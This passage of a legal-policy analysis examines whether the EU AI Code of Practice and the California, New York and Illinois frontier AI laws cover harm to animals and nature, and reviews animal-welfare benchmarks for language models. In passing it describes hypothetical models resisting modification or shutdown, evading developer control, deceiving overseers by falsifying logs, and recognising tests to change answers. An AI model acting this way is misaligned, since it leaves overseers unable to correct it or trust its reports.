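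The wider reading fits the rest of the Code less well, because most of the Code concerns harm done by models, not harm done to them. It is still possible, since Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and a sentient model could suffer during training. The conflict is sharper over control, because a sentient model might have an interest in avoiding modification and shutdown. The Code treats a model's harmful resistance to having its goals modified as a source of risk, and people's inability to shut a model down is part of one of the four risks that every signatory must assess.

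Reading "non-human welfare" as animal welfare seems the better interpretation for now, because the drafting history and the Treaty support it. Under the current wording, the AI Office could still include AI systems later without amending the Code.

### The argument from Article 13 of the Treaty

The strongest legal support for giving the phrase real content comes from Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The argument runs as follows:

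1. Animals are sentient beings. The Treaty states this itself, so nobody has to prove it in court.
2. Because they are sentient, the EU and its member states must "pay full regard to the welfare requirements of animals" when they formulate and implement certain policies. The list of policies includes the internal market.
3. The AI Act is an internal-market law, since its main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty.
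4. The EU therefore had to pay full regard to animal welfare when it wrote the Act, and must do so when it implements the Act.
5. Approving the Code, writing guidance and supervising developers are all ways of implementing the Act.
6. The Commission and the AI Office should therefore consider animal welfare when they do these things, at least where general-purpose models could affect it.

Advocates also rely on "research and technological development", which is in the same list. This argument is weaker because in the Treaty this policy mainly means the EU's support for research, and the legislators did not base the AI Act on it.

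The premises are sound, but they support only a modest conclusion. Article 13 TFEU binds the EU and its member states, not companies, so a developer cannot breach it. The duty to pay "full regard" to animal welfare governs how the institutions make decisions, but leaves them free to put other interests first.

In *Jippes* (2001), a Dutch owner of sheep and goats challenged the EU's ban on vaccinating animals against foot-and-mouth disease. The Court of Justice held that animal welfare was not a general principle of EU law, but that the protocol that preceded Article 13 required the institutions to take it into account. The Court found that they had done so and upheld the ban. Someone challenging the AI Act could point out that its text shows no sign that legislators considered animal welfare. But courts give legislators wide discretion, and a judge would be reluctant to strike down an AI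 law over a subject that few people raised while it was going through Parliament.

Article 13 also contains an exception requiring the EU to respect member states' laws and customs, in particular those on religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. Spanish law protects bullfighting as cultural heritage, so the Commission would have a weak legal case for stopping AI systems from promoting bullfights. A member state may still restrict a custom to protect animals. In *Centraal Israëlitisch Consistorie van België* (2020), the Court upheld a Flemish law that required stunning before religious slaughter, and treated animal welfare as an objective of general interest. Most harms on modern farms have little to do with rites or heritage, so the exception rarely applies to them.

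Some scholars want to go beyond Article 13. In their edited book on animals and the Charter, Herlin-Karnell and Arvidsson (2025) ask whether values such as dignity and solidarity already extend in part to animals, and whether the Charter should contain specific rights for them. If the Charter contained such rights, harm to animals could count as an effect on fundamental rights under Article 3(65), without "society" having to be read more broadly.

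### What developers have published

Signatories of the Code's safety chapter include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Their published safety frameworks focus on dangers close to the Code's four compulsory risks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Under that definition, the deaths of animals would count only as economic damage. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, the automation of AI research and models that escape control.

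Readers can learn little from these documents about how a company treats the Code's other examples. The full Model Reports go only to the AI Office, so a signatory could have considered animal welfare and rejected it without any public record of it.

Developers have published more about the resources that AI uses. In July 2025 Mistral estimated that training its Large 2 model and running it for 18 months had caused about 20,400 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions and used 281,000 cubic metres of water. A month later Google estimated that the median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of energy. These figures do not cover harm that a model's behaviour might cause to nature.

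If "non-human" is read to include AI models, Anthropic has gone further than the Code requires. Its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included an assessment of the model's welfare, two months before the Commission released the final Code. Anthropic later let the model end persistently abusive conversations, as a precaution in case the model has interests.

### Testing models with AnimalHarmBench

Some of the people who campaigned for the Code's reference to non-human welfare have built tests that could give developers the evidence they would need to take it seriously. The best known is AnimalHarmBench, which Kanepajs and colleagues first presented in June 2025. The first version contained more than 3,000 questions, some written by AI and others taken from Reddit. One asked how to torture a small animal. Three language models judged whether each answer from the model being tested raised, lowered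 or did not change the risk of harm to animals.

In the first version of the test, the judges often disagreed, with correlations of only about 0.35 to 0.40 between their scores. Sentient Futures, the organisation behind the test, says it also penalised answers that might help someone break the law, even to rescue an animal, while treating legal practices such as intensive farming as neutral. A model could therefore score well by refusing to answer or by deferring to existing law.

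Version 2.0 has 26 questions and 13 criteria. A judging model checks, for example, whether an answer considers the animals' interests, gives more weight to severe harm than to minor harm, admits uncertainty about which creatures can feel, and avoids attributing feelings to things that plainly have none. Each answer receives a score between 0 and 1 based on the criteria that apply, and the tested model's overall score is the average.

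| Model | Score on version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, after extra training on animal welfare | 0.723 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 |
| Grok-4-fast | 0.704 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.650 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, unmodified | 0.555 |

Newer models have since replaced all of these. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, a public leaderboard, tracks how current ones reason about animal welfare.

CaML trained the small Llama model on about 3,000 extra synthetic examples, and it rose from last place to first. This may mean that developers can improve their models' treatment of animals with little extra training, or that the test is easy to learn. One of the test's developers found that models score close to 100% if they see the marking criteria first.

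One question also shows why a test of welfare cannot serve as a test of environmental harm. When asked whether to save a farmed pig or a wild boar, Claude Haiku chose the boar, because losing it would reduce biodiversity, while a farmer can breed another pig. An ecocentrist would probably have given the same answer, but the judge marked it wrong on the ground that an animal's wildness does not determine how much its interests matter.

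Other researchers doubt that question-and-answer tests reveal much about how models behave. In *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?*, Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that AnimalHarmBench relies on single questions that make the ethical issue explicit. They have built a test that uses longer, adversarial conversations. *An Empirical Review of the Animal Harm Benchmark* warns that survey-style tests can give biased results because a model may recognise that it is being tested and change its answers.

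Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, tested what models do when nobody mentions animals. They asked ten models to act as travel agents and book an outing from six to eight options, at least one of which exploited animals. For example, a customer might ask for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, with options including a bullfight and a flamenco show. Choosing at random would have avoided the harmful options 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them in 64.7% of trials, and the other nine models did so significantly less often. GPT-5.5 avoided them in 19%.

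These figures look worse than they are because the harmful option was designed to be the closest match to each request, so a model that simply tried to please the customer would score below chance. The same models' scores rose by between 17 and 77 percentage points when their instructions described a travel company that cared about "the people, animals, and places" a trip touches, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%. The models could evidently recognise the welfare problem but mostly did not act on it unprompted.

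Brazilek and colleagues overstate their case when they present their test as a way to measure a systemic risk that the Code identifies. The Code gives non-human welfare only as an example, and a much weaker model could easily book a bullfight. The test would still help a signatory early in its search for systemic risks, as evidence of how a model tends to behave.

A small group has produced most of this work. Kanepajs took part in the campaign for the clause and co-wrote both newer tests, and Moret contributed to version 2.0 of AnimalHarmBench. The AI Office would have good reason to want tests from people with no stake in the clause, although this involvement doesn't make the results wrong.

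### Objections to including animal welfare

The Code does not define "non-human welfare", and a company cannot easily assess risks to it without knowing whether the term covers shrimp, wild mice or its own software. The same list also includes "public mental health" and "concentration of power" without defining them. The AI Office could solve much of the problem with a page of guidance that named the animals covered and gave a few examples of large-scale harm.

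The lack of an agreed measure is a more serious difficulty. Scientists can measure welfare on a farm reasonably well. The EU-funded Welfare Quality project, for example, developed methods that score signs such as lameness, wounds and fear of people. Linking those signs to a particular AI model is much harder, and tests like AnimalHarmBench measure what a model writes rather than its effects on animals. However, the Code requires developers to assess manipulation even though they face a similar measurement problem there.

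Animal welfare can also conflict with human interests. For example, a model that refused to help test new medicines on animals could delay a treatment that people need. But the Code does not require such refusals, and providers can consider human benefits when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Similarly, EU law already allows researchers to use animals only if the expected benefit justifies the harm and no satisfactory alternative exists.

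A related worry is that developers would impose a minority's morals on their users. Most Europeans eat meat, and many would resent a recipe assistant that lectured them about it. This objection has more force against tests that reward models for raising animal welfare unprompted than against risk assessment, because a developer can measure a model's effects on animals without making the model lecture users. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) adds that leaving the subject alone is not neutral either, because models learn from human writing and may entrench its attitudes to animals if they reproduce them uncritically.

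### Proposals to change the law

In July 2025, some advocates proposed amending the AI Act itself to add the protection of sentient non-humans, including animals and any sentient AI, to the aims in Article 1. Providers of high-risk systems would have to assess risks to the wellbeing of sentient non-humans, and systems that significantly affect them would form a new high-risk category. Serious harm to them would become a reportable incident. Experts in animal welfare and artificial sentience would join the Act's advisory bodies.

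The same proposals would ban AI systems that worsen the wellbeing of animals used for food, clothing, labour, experiments or entertainment. This could outlaw a good deal of farm automation and would face fierce opposition from the livestock industry. The change to incident reporting looks far more achievable. It would add a few words to a definition that already covers the environment and property, extending it to farmed animals that suffer without losing their commercial value.

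The Harder Problem Action Fund is targeting the Commission's review of the whole Act under Article 112, due by August 2029 and every four years after that. Through its campaign, Sentient 112, the fund seeks joint submissions from several organisations, as well as welfare criteria that officials could measure. It also hopes to interest the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. The fund describes Article 112 as creating formal channels for outside evidence, which somewhat overstates the 2024 text. The Commission must take account of findings from the EU institutions and "other relevant bodies or sources", but it does not have to hold a consultation. The fund also saw the Digital Omnibus as an opportunity, but that ended when the amendments became law in July 2026.

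The AI Office could add a definition of non-human welfare to the Code's glossary earlier, when it reviews the Code. It has undertaken to carry out a review at least every two years, which means by about the middle of 2027, and it can update the Code without new legislation.

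## Catastrophic risk in the California and New York laws

Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice must at least consider animals and the environment when they search for risks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act contain no similar requirement. Most duties in the two state laws depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which both legislatures defined by harm to people and property.

### The shared definition

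The California text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial online copy, and the New York text in the amending bill published by the New York State Senate (2026). The two definitions match almost word for word. A risk is catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. A frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would "materially contribute" to the harm.
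3. More than 50 people would die or suffer serious injuries, or property damage and losses would exceed $1 billion.
4. The harm would arise from a single incident.
5. The incident would involve the model in one of three kinds of conduct.

The conduct must be one of the following:

- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
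- evading the control of its developer or user.

Neither law defines "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal use, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable developer could anticipate it, and material if it is significant enough to affect a decision. The legislatures set no minimum probability, so even a small chance of a very large disaster might qualify. A model can "materially contribute" to deaths without being their only cause, for example by helping a terrorist make a nerve agent that the terrorist then releases.

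Casualties and property damage have separate thresholds, and meeting either is enough. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither. Deaths and serious injuries are counted together, but only if the victims are people. Harm to animals, land and water can count only as property damage.

The single-incident condition fits explosions and attacks better than most damage to nature, which tends to build up over time. If a frontier model's farming advice poisoned a bay over ten years, it would be hard to identify a single incident, however high the eventual cost.

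Both laws also exclude three sources of risk. The first is information that people can already find in a substantially similar form outside a foundation model. The second is lawful activity of the federal government. The third is harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The third exclusion adds little, because the definition already requires a material contribution. The first could matter more for wildlife, since much of what a poisoner or poacher needs to know is already in books or online.

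### Conduct before size

Because a risk must meet every condition, an ecological disaster of any size can fall outside the definition. Suppose a frontier model runs the controls of a chemical plant, misreads a sensor and empties a tank into a river, killing every fish for 200 kilometres. The model has not helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or committed any of the four listed crimes, which do not include polluting a river, though that can be a crime. The incident would probably fail the conduct condition even if the spill killed 100 people who drank the water.

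The word "evades" suggests a model that gets around restrictions, not one that makes a mistake. A lawyer might still argue that a model "evades" control whenever it acts against its operator's wishes and nobody can stop it in time.

Suppose a model with no human oversight hacks into the same plant and opens the valve. This is a cyberattack, so it meets the conduct condition. The harm to the river is the same, but the incident still doesn't qualify unless it also kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage.

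The weapons category does not require the weapon to target people. Federal criminal law defines biological agents to include those that cause disease in animals or plants or damage the environment. California's penal code makes it a crime to use a weapon of mass destruction in a form that may do widespread damage to wildlife and public waters. If a court followed these definitions, a model that helped someone release a lethal disease among wild birds would meet the conduct condition. The risk would probably not meet the size condition, unless the disease could also spread to people or cause enormous losses on poultry farms.

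### What depends on the definition

The definition determines which risks a large developer must cover in its published framework and in its transparency report for each new model. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. A developer can meet all of these duties without considering effects on ecosystems.

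Several other rules have the same limit. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a false claim that a model poses no danger to wildlife would not break this rule. California's special whistleblower protection covers certain safety staff who disclose a danger to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk", or a violation of the frontier AI law. An employee who found that a model was helping customers trap protected birds would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal activity.

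A developer could choose to include ecological harm in its framework, but this voluntary promise might not be legally binding. Large developers must comply with their own frameworks and can face penalties if they don't, but both laws define a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks. A company that broke a promise about wildlife could therefore argue that the promise was never legally part of its framework, even if it appeared in the same document.

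### Critical safety incidents

Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
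- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Theft of weights and loss of control are reportable if they lead to even one injury, a much lower threshold than the one for catastrophic risk. A court would be very unlikely to count injuries to animals, although neither law specifies that the "death or bodily injury" must be a person's, and a literal reading would include a dog killed by an escaped model. Both legislatures describe the purpose of reporting as protecting public safety, and "bodily injury" in American law normally means injury to a person.

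An earlier California text would have covered more harm to animals, though only as property. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing, describes a version in which loss of control was also reportable if it caused any property damage. If an escaped model had shut off the ventilation in a barn and suffocated a farmer's chickens, the event would have been reportable. By September, the legislature had removed property damage from the loss-of-control category, so such an event is now reportable only if it injures someone or falls into another category.

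Deception is the only reporting trigger that does not require harm to have occurred. If a model at a waste company falsified its logs to hide from its developer that it was arranging illegal dumping, the developer might well have to report the deception, because a model that deceives its overseers may also be able to escape their control. The dumping itself would not affect this duty.

Under the EU's rules, by contrast, serious harm to the environment is enough on its own to count as a serious incident. If an escaped frontier model destroyed a wetland without hurting anyone or causing $1 billion in property damage, its developer might have to report it to the EU's AI Office but not to California authorities.

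### Where nature does appear

The state laws mention nature mainly as something AI could help people manage. Both laws begin with findings on AI's potential benefits, including "wildfire forecasting and prevention", along with climate science in California's law and climate modelling in New York's. The findings present these as benefits for the states' residents and economies, and impose no duties on developers.

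SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to give researchers access to computing power like that of large companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an updated analysis from September 2025, describes CalCompute's purpose as advancing AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The consortium planning it must at least foster research that benefits the public and expand access to computing. Neither task concerns the environment, so the consortium can decide how much "sustainable" requires in practice. The project also depends on state funding. Even a strict environmental standard for CalCompute would not cover the private data centres where companies train frontier models.

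### From SB 1047 to the present text

The definition derives from SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, the California state senator who also wrote SB 53. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Legislators in both states changed the numbers and the listed conduct several times before settling on the same text.

| Text | Harm to people | Financial measure | Conduct or cause |
|---|---|---|---|
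| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Mass casualties, with no number | At least $500 million in damage | Weapons of the four kinds; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; a wide range of crimes with limited human oversight; other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity |
| RAISE Act as introduced in 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property | Weapons of the four kinds; a wide range of crimes with limited human intervention |
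| SB 53 as of 8 July 2025 | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | Weapons of the four kinds; conducting or assisting in a cyberattack; extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony; evading control |
| Final SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | Weapons of the four kinds; unsupervised cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion or theft; evading control |

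The threshold for harm to people fell over time, but the range of conduct covered also narrowed, which matters more for nature. The New York State Senate's text of the original RAISE Act covered any crime in the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, which would have included deliberate or reckless destruction of other people's property.

California's July text covered any serious felony, which in California includes arson of forest land. The final text lists only four crimes, and arson is not among them. If a model acting alone directed drones to start a forest fire that destroyed $2 billion of homes but injured nobody, the risk would now count as catastrophic only if the model had also evaded control or carried out a cyberattack.

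The July text also covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A series of smaller acts, such as a model arranging the dumping of waste at hundreds of sites, could have counted as a "scheme" but is hard to describe as a "single incident". SB 1047 was broader still, because its last category was open-ended. A court would still have had to treat an ecological disaster as a grave harm to "public safety and security", which is plausible for a poisoned reservoir but hard to argue for damage to a remote valley.

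### Why legislators chose these harms

Newsom objected to SB 1047 mainly because it selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether companies used them in risky settings. After the veto he convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended that policymakers focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already faces from older technologies such as search engines.

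The Assembly committee linked the definition of catastrophic risk to this advice. It explained that each listed kind of conduct had previously required expert knowledge. For example, a search engine might lead someone to a list of deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could guide that person through making a new one. Wiener's statement for the July hearing cited the expert report's concern about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

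The committee's July analysis described the threshold for the size of the harm as high enough that "only the most dire situations are captured". In the same month, the committee proposed lowering the number of victims from 100 to 50, among a set of clarifying and technical amendments, and gave no reason for choosing 50.

The committee knew that AI could harm the environment. Both analyses summarise the *International AI Safety Report*, which lists environmental risks among the systemic risks of widespread AI use. They count environmental impacts among the harms that have already happened, and treat loss of control as more speculative. The July analysis mentions climate change only to argue for independent audits, suggesting that such audits in the energy sector could have changed the course of the climate crisis.

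Neither analysis records a proposal to add environmental harm to the definition. The supporters' letters focus on transparency, and the opponents' letters on cost, trade secrets and vague wording. AI for Animals (since renamed Sentient Futures), the organisation behind AnimalHarmBench, was a registered supporter, but it appears only in a long list of names, with no separate argument about animals. Environmental harm therefore seems to have been left out more because nobody pressed the issue than because advocates of environmental protection were defeated, as they were in the EU negotiations.

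Industry groups pressed for a narrower definition. In a July letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to including a "scheme, or course of conduct" alongside a single incident, and the final text dropped those words. They also suggested excluding publicly available data, non-material contributions and, apparently, federal operations, and the three exclusions in the final law correspond closely to those requests. They suggested excluding blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats as well, but legislators kept extortion, theft and cyberattacks.

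### The case for a narrow threshold

A definition that triggers penalties needs to be clear enough for companies to follow. The number of deaths and the dollar value of damage are crude measures, but prosecutors can prove them and companies can use them to plan. Even so, the industry association Chamber of Progress complained that the July text, with its numbers and listed capabilities, was "vague and overreaching". "Serious environmental harm" would have been harder to apply. The European Commission needed two directives and a list of four factors to explain similar words, and it still hasn't adopted final guidance.

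The argument from marginal risk also supports leaving out much ordinary environmental damage. People could dump chemicals in rivers and overuse fertiliser long before frontier models existed. A company that has to look for every such harm may have less time for the few dangers that only the most capable models create. Newsom had also already vetoed one broad bill, and each extra category of harm would have given opponents another reason to resist the next one.

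Environmental law still applies. The federal Clean Water Act prohibits unpermitted discharges from industrial sites, and California's Fish and Game Code forbids letting substances harmful to fish, plants, mammals or birds enter the state's waters. An operator cannot escape these rules by blaming its software. The RAISE Act expressly leaves duties under other laws in place. In the case of the chemical tank, these existing rules are a good reason not to duplicate pollution rules in an AI law.

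### Objections

The need for a countable threshold does not explain why only human losses count. Legislators could have based an ecological threshold on square kilometres of destroyed habitat or the extinction of a species. Measuring either would require an ecologist, but both are more definite than "serious harm". The final laws also mostly require developers to describe how they assess risks, so precision matters less than it would have in a law that banned dangerous models.

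A focus on marginal risk does not always exclude harm to nature. For example, a frontier model might guide an amateur through building a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population, and the release might wipe out a species of frog. This would be the kind of expert-level biological assistance the committee feared. But if the frog had no commercial value and no one fell ill, the harm would still be too small to qualify as a catastrophic risk.

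Environmental law helps little in that case. It mainly binds the person who releases the organism, who may be impossible to find or unable to pay, and a court cannot bring the frog back. The developer can better prevent the harm, because it can test the model and block the assistance before the model is released.

Leaving nature to environmental law therefore makes good sense for spills and everyday resource use, but much less sense for deliberate ecological attacks. Legislators could cover such attacks with a short addition to the measure of size, since the conduct condition may already include weapons against animals and plants. This would add little work for developers, who already test whether their models can help with biological weapons.

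### How the definition could change

California's built-in review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which models and companies the law covers. The department must consider input from academics, industry and others, but an environmental group's request to add ecosystems to the definition of catastrophic risk would fall outside this review. The legislature could still amend that definition at any time.

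New York offers a more direct route to counting environmental harm. From 2028, the office that administers the RAISE Act must publish an annual report that includes any "recommended updates to this article". "Article" here covers the whole Act, so the office could recommend that change.

The office can also make rules, including rules on the information that developers provide after a critical safety incident. It could plausibly require them to describe any damage to wildlife or water. Such a rule would apply only to incidents that already meet the statute's definition, because an agency cannot change that definition.

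A further New York bill, introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026), would make the definition of catastrophic risk more important without changing it. Under the bill, the office would set minimum standards for developers' frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". These standards could require companies to reduce risks, not just describe how they handle them. Civil society groups could comment on the standards, but the standards would still cover only risks that meet the existing definition.

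### Copies in Illinois and Congress

Illinois has adopted the same approach. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). Most of its duties, including annual independent audits, begin in January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the act's definitions and thresholds closely track those in California and New York. A news report on the signing gives the property damage threshold as $1 million, but this looks like an error for $1 billion.

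That report, WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), also quotes the bill's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen. Adapting the proverb about teaching a man to fish, she warned that an AI taught to fish "might just empty the whole river", meaning that AI might pursue a goal too far. Under this kind of definition, actually emptying a river would be a catastrophe only if it also caused enough human casualties or property damage and involved one of the listed kinds of conduct.

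A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, repeats the definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, then adds a second category, "child safety risk", with its own definition and reporting duty. A child safety incident can involve a single child, so it need not meet the threshold of 50 people. Legislators could add an "ecological risk" category in the same way, with its own measure of severity, without changing the existing definition.

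Two federal proposals from 2026 also follow the state model. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, largely matches the states' definition of catastrophic risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July, the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had turned part of that draft into the FRONTIER Act.

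*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, summarises a definition of catastrophic risk that covers nearly the same conduct as the state laws, with the same numerical thresholds and three exclusions. The main addition is cyber weapons, alongside the four kinds of weapon already listed. If Congress passed this text, environmental advocates would have to seek changes in Washington as well as in the states.

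The FRONTIER Act differs more in its reporting rules. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, three of its four triggers for a critical safety incident require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception of the developer, and loss of control. If a model escaped and damaged only a forest, its developer would therefore have to report the escape to the federal government, but it would have to do so even if the forest were unharmed.

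## Property damage as a measure of harm to animals and nature

Under the California and New York laws, an incident involving one of the listed kinds of conduct can qualify as catastrophic if it causes more than $1 billion in property damage, even if human casualties fall below the laws' threshold. A dead animal or a ruined wetland counts towards this total only if it is property and someone can put a price on it.

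AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) both define property as "tangible or intangible property". The definition is circular, but it covers patents, data and legal rights as well as physical things. Neither legislature specified whose property counts, where it must be or how to value it, and neither excluded the developer's own property. The weights of a leading model may be worth more than $1 billion, so a model that escaped and destroyed its developer's only copies could arguably meet the size threshold without harming anyone else.

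Neither law counts a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this exclusion among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. If a fire destroyed a timber company's forests, the property damage would include the lost trees but not the drop in the company's share price.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter gives property a slightly larger role. It counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident if the theft leads to any loss of property, so the death of one farm animal would be enough. But this wider definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects, not what they may disclose.

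### Who owns an animal

The California Civil Code defines ownership as the right to possess and use a thing to the exclusion of others, and it allows people to own all domestic animals. Cattle, hens and family dogs are therefore property, as are crops, orchards and planted timber. New York law also treats them as property.

Wild animals are harder to classify. Under section 656 of the California Civil Code, which dates from 1872, people can own a living wild animal only if it is on their land, tame, in their possession, or disabled and under immediate pursuit. A hatchery salmon therefore stops being someone's property once it has swum out to sea, and a landowner's claim to a deer ends when the deer leaves the land.

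New York appears to go much further. Section 11-0105 of the New York Environmental Conservation Law, *State ownership and control* (2014), provides that the state "owns all fish, game, wildlife, shellfish, crustacea and protected insects", except those in lawful private ownership. If this is taken literally, a model that wiped out the state's wild birds would destroy state property.

The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that interpretation in *United States v. Long Cove Seafood Inc* (1978). Prosecutors had charged 33 people over undersized clams from the Great South Bay off Long Island, arguing that the clams were stolen because New York owned them. The court said the state keeps title only "for the purpose of regulating and controlling their use and disposition". It added that poaching in New York is not larceny against the state, and that the state does not pay for the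 damage wild animals do, as someone who possessed them normally would.

Clams are an exception to the rule that wild animals generally have no owner. Because they hardly move, they belong to whoever owns the seabed, which in parts of the bay is a town. If a toxin in the water killed both clams and fish, the clams would be property but the fish probably would not.

A year later, in *Hughes v. Oklahoma* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the theory behind such statutes, that a state owns its wild animals on behalf of its citizens. Oklahoma had convicted a Texas minnow dealer of taking wild minnows out of the state to sell, and its courts relied on an 1896 precedent that had accepted the theory. The Court overruled that precedent and called state ownership a "19th-century legal fiction". The case concerned trade between states, and the Court left states free to conserve wildlife by other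 means.

California's courts now describe the state as a trustee of wildlife. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. FPL Group* (2008), a conservation group sued the operators of wind turbines at Altamont Pass, alleging that the turbines had killed tens of thousands of birds. The California Court of Appeal agreed that state ownership of wildlife was a fiction, but held that the state has a duty to protect wildlife for the public. The group lost because it should have sued the responsible agencies instead of the companies.

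The same group had also sued under California's unfair competition law, which requires a claimant to have lost money or property. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's case summary, *Center for Biological Diversity v. FPL Group, Inc* (2006), the trial court held that the public's interest in the birds did not meet this requirement. That ruling concerned the group's own loss, so it did not decide whether the state had lost property.

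### Whether state-held wildlife counts

A lawyer could argue that killing wildlife counts as property damage under SB 53. Section 1600 of the California Fish and Game Code declares fish and wildlife "the property of the people", and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not require that property be privately owned. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. Its definition of property is very broad, and because the legislature expressly excluded losses in share value, it arguably meant other kinds of property to count.

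*United States v. Bengis* (2011) offers some further support. The Second Circuit held that South Africa had a property interest in rock lobsters that a smuggling ring had taken in excess of legal quotas. South African officials had the right to seize and sell illegally caught lobsters, and the court treated the lost proceeds as lost property. If a frontier model organised poaching on a huge scale, a state with similar powers could make the same argument. The argument would not cover a poisoned river, because South Africa's right arose only when someone caught the animal.

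On the narrower reading, "the property of the people" describes a power to regulate. An owner in the Civil Code's sense can exclude others, which no government can do with migrating geese. Legislators who want polluters to pay for wildlife also tend to list natural resources separately from property, whereas SB 53 mentions only property. California's oil-spill law, in the copy at Counsel Stack, lists them separately, as does the federal statute summarised in ELR's *Oil Pollution Act*. Under the federal statute, owners and lessees claim for damaged property, and public trustees claim for natural resources.

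Section 2014 of the California Fish and Game Code lets the state recover damages from anyone who unlawfully or negligently destroys a protected bird, mammal, fish, reptile or amphibian. California can therefore put a monetary value on dead wildlife. But the killing creates the state's claim for damages, so it's hard to describe that claim as property that the killing destroyed.

Courts in both states seem more likely to adopt the narrower reading. SB 53 must be construed liberally to serve its purposes, but the legislature's findings concern danger to the public, not to wildlife. The case against counting wildlife is stronger in New York, because the RAISE Act has no instruction on liberal construction and a federal court has already interpreted the ownership statute in *Long Cove*, although its reading of state law does not bind New York's courts. Developers will probably decide the question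 first, when they write their risk frameworks, and most have little reason to choose the broader reading.

Even the broader reading would not protect animals directly, since a condor would count only as the property of the people of California. Yet the state's wildlife policy, which the Court of Appeal quoted in the Altamont case, aims to preserve species for their "intrinsic and ecological values" as well as for human benefit. California legislators could have used similar wording in SB 53 but did not.

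### Land, water and what nobody owns

Habitat often has a clearer owner than the animals living in it. The federal government owns nearly half of California, and the states own parks, forests and much of the land under tidal waters. Damage to trees and soil on this land is property damage, and its monetary value can include ecological losses.

In 2000, Union Pacific Railroad workers started a fire that burned about 52,000 acres, mostly in national forests. A federal judge ruled that the government could seek damages for lost habitat and scenery as well as timber, and the company settled in 2008 for $102 million. At the same rate per acre, a fire would have to burn about 510,000 acres of public forest to reach $1 billion. Destruction on that scale is realistic, since two fires in California, in 2020 and 2021, each burned more than 900,000 acres. Part of the $1 billion would reflect harm to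 habitat, even if the animals themselves were given no monetary value.

Under California's Water Code, all water in the state is the property of the people, but a state appeals court held in 2000, in an insurance dispute over a toxic waste site, that this gives the state a power to regulate groundwater, not ordinary ownership. Farmers and cities own rights to use water, which are intangible property. If a spill made a river unusable, their losses could count even if the loss of its fish did not.

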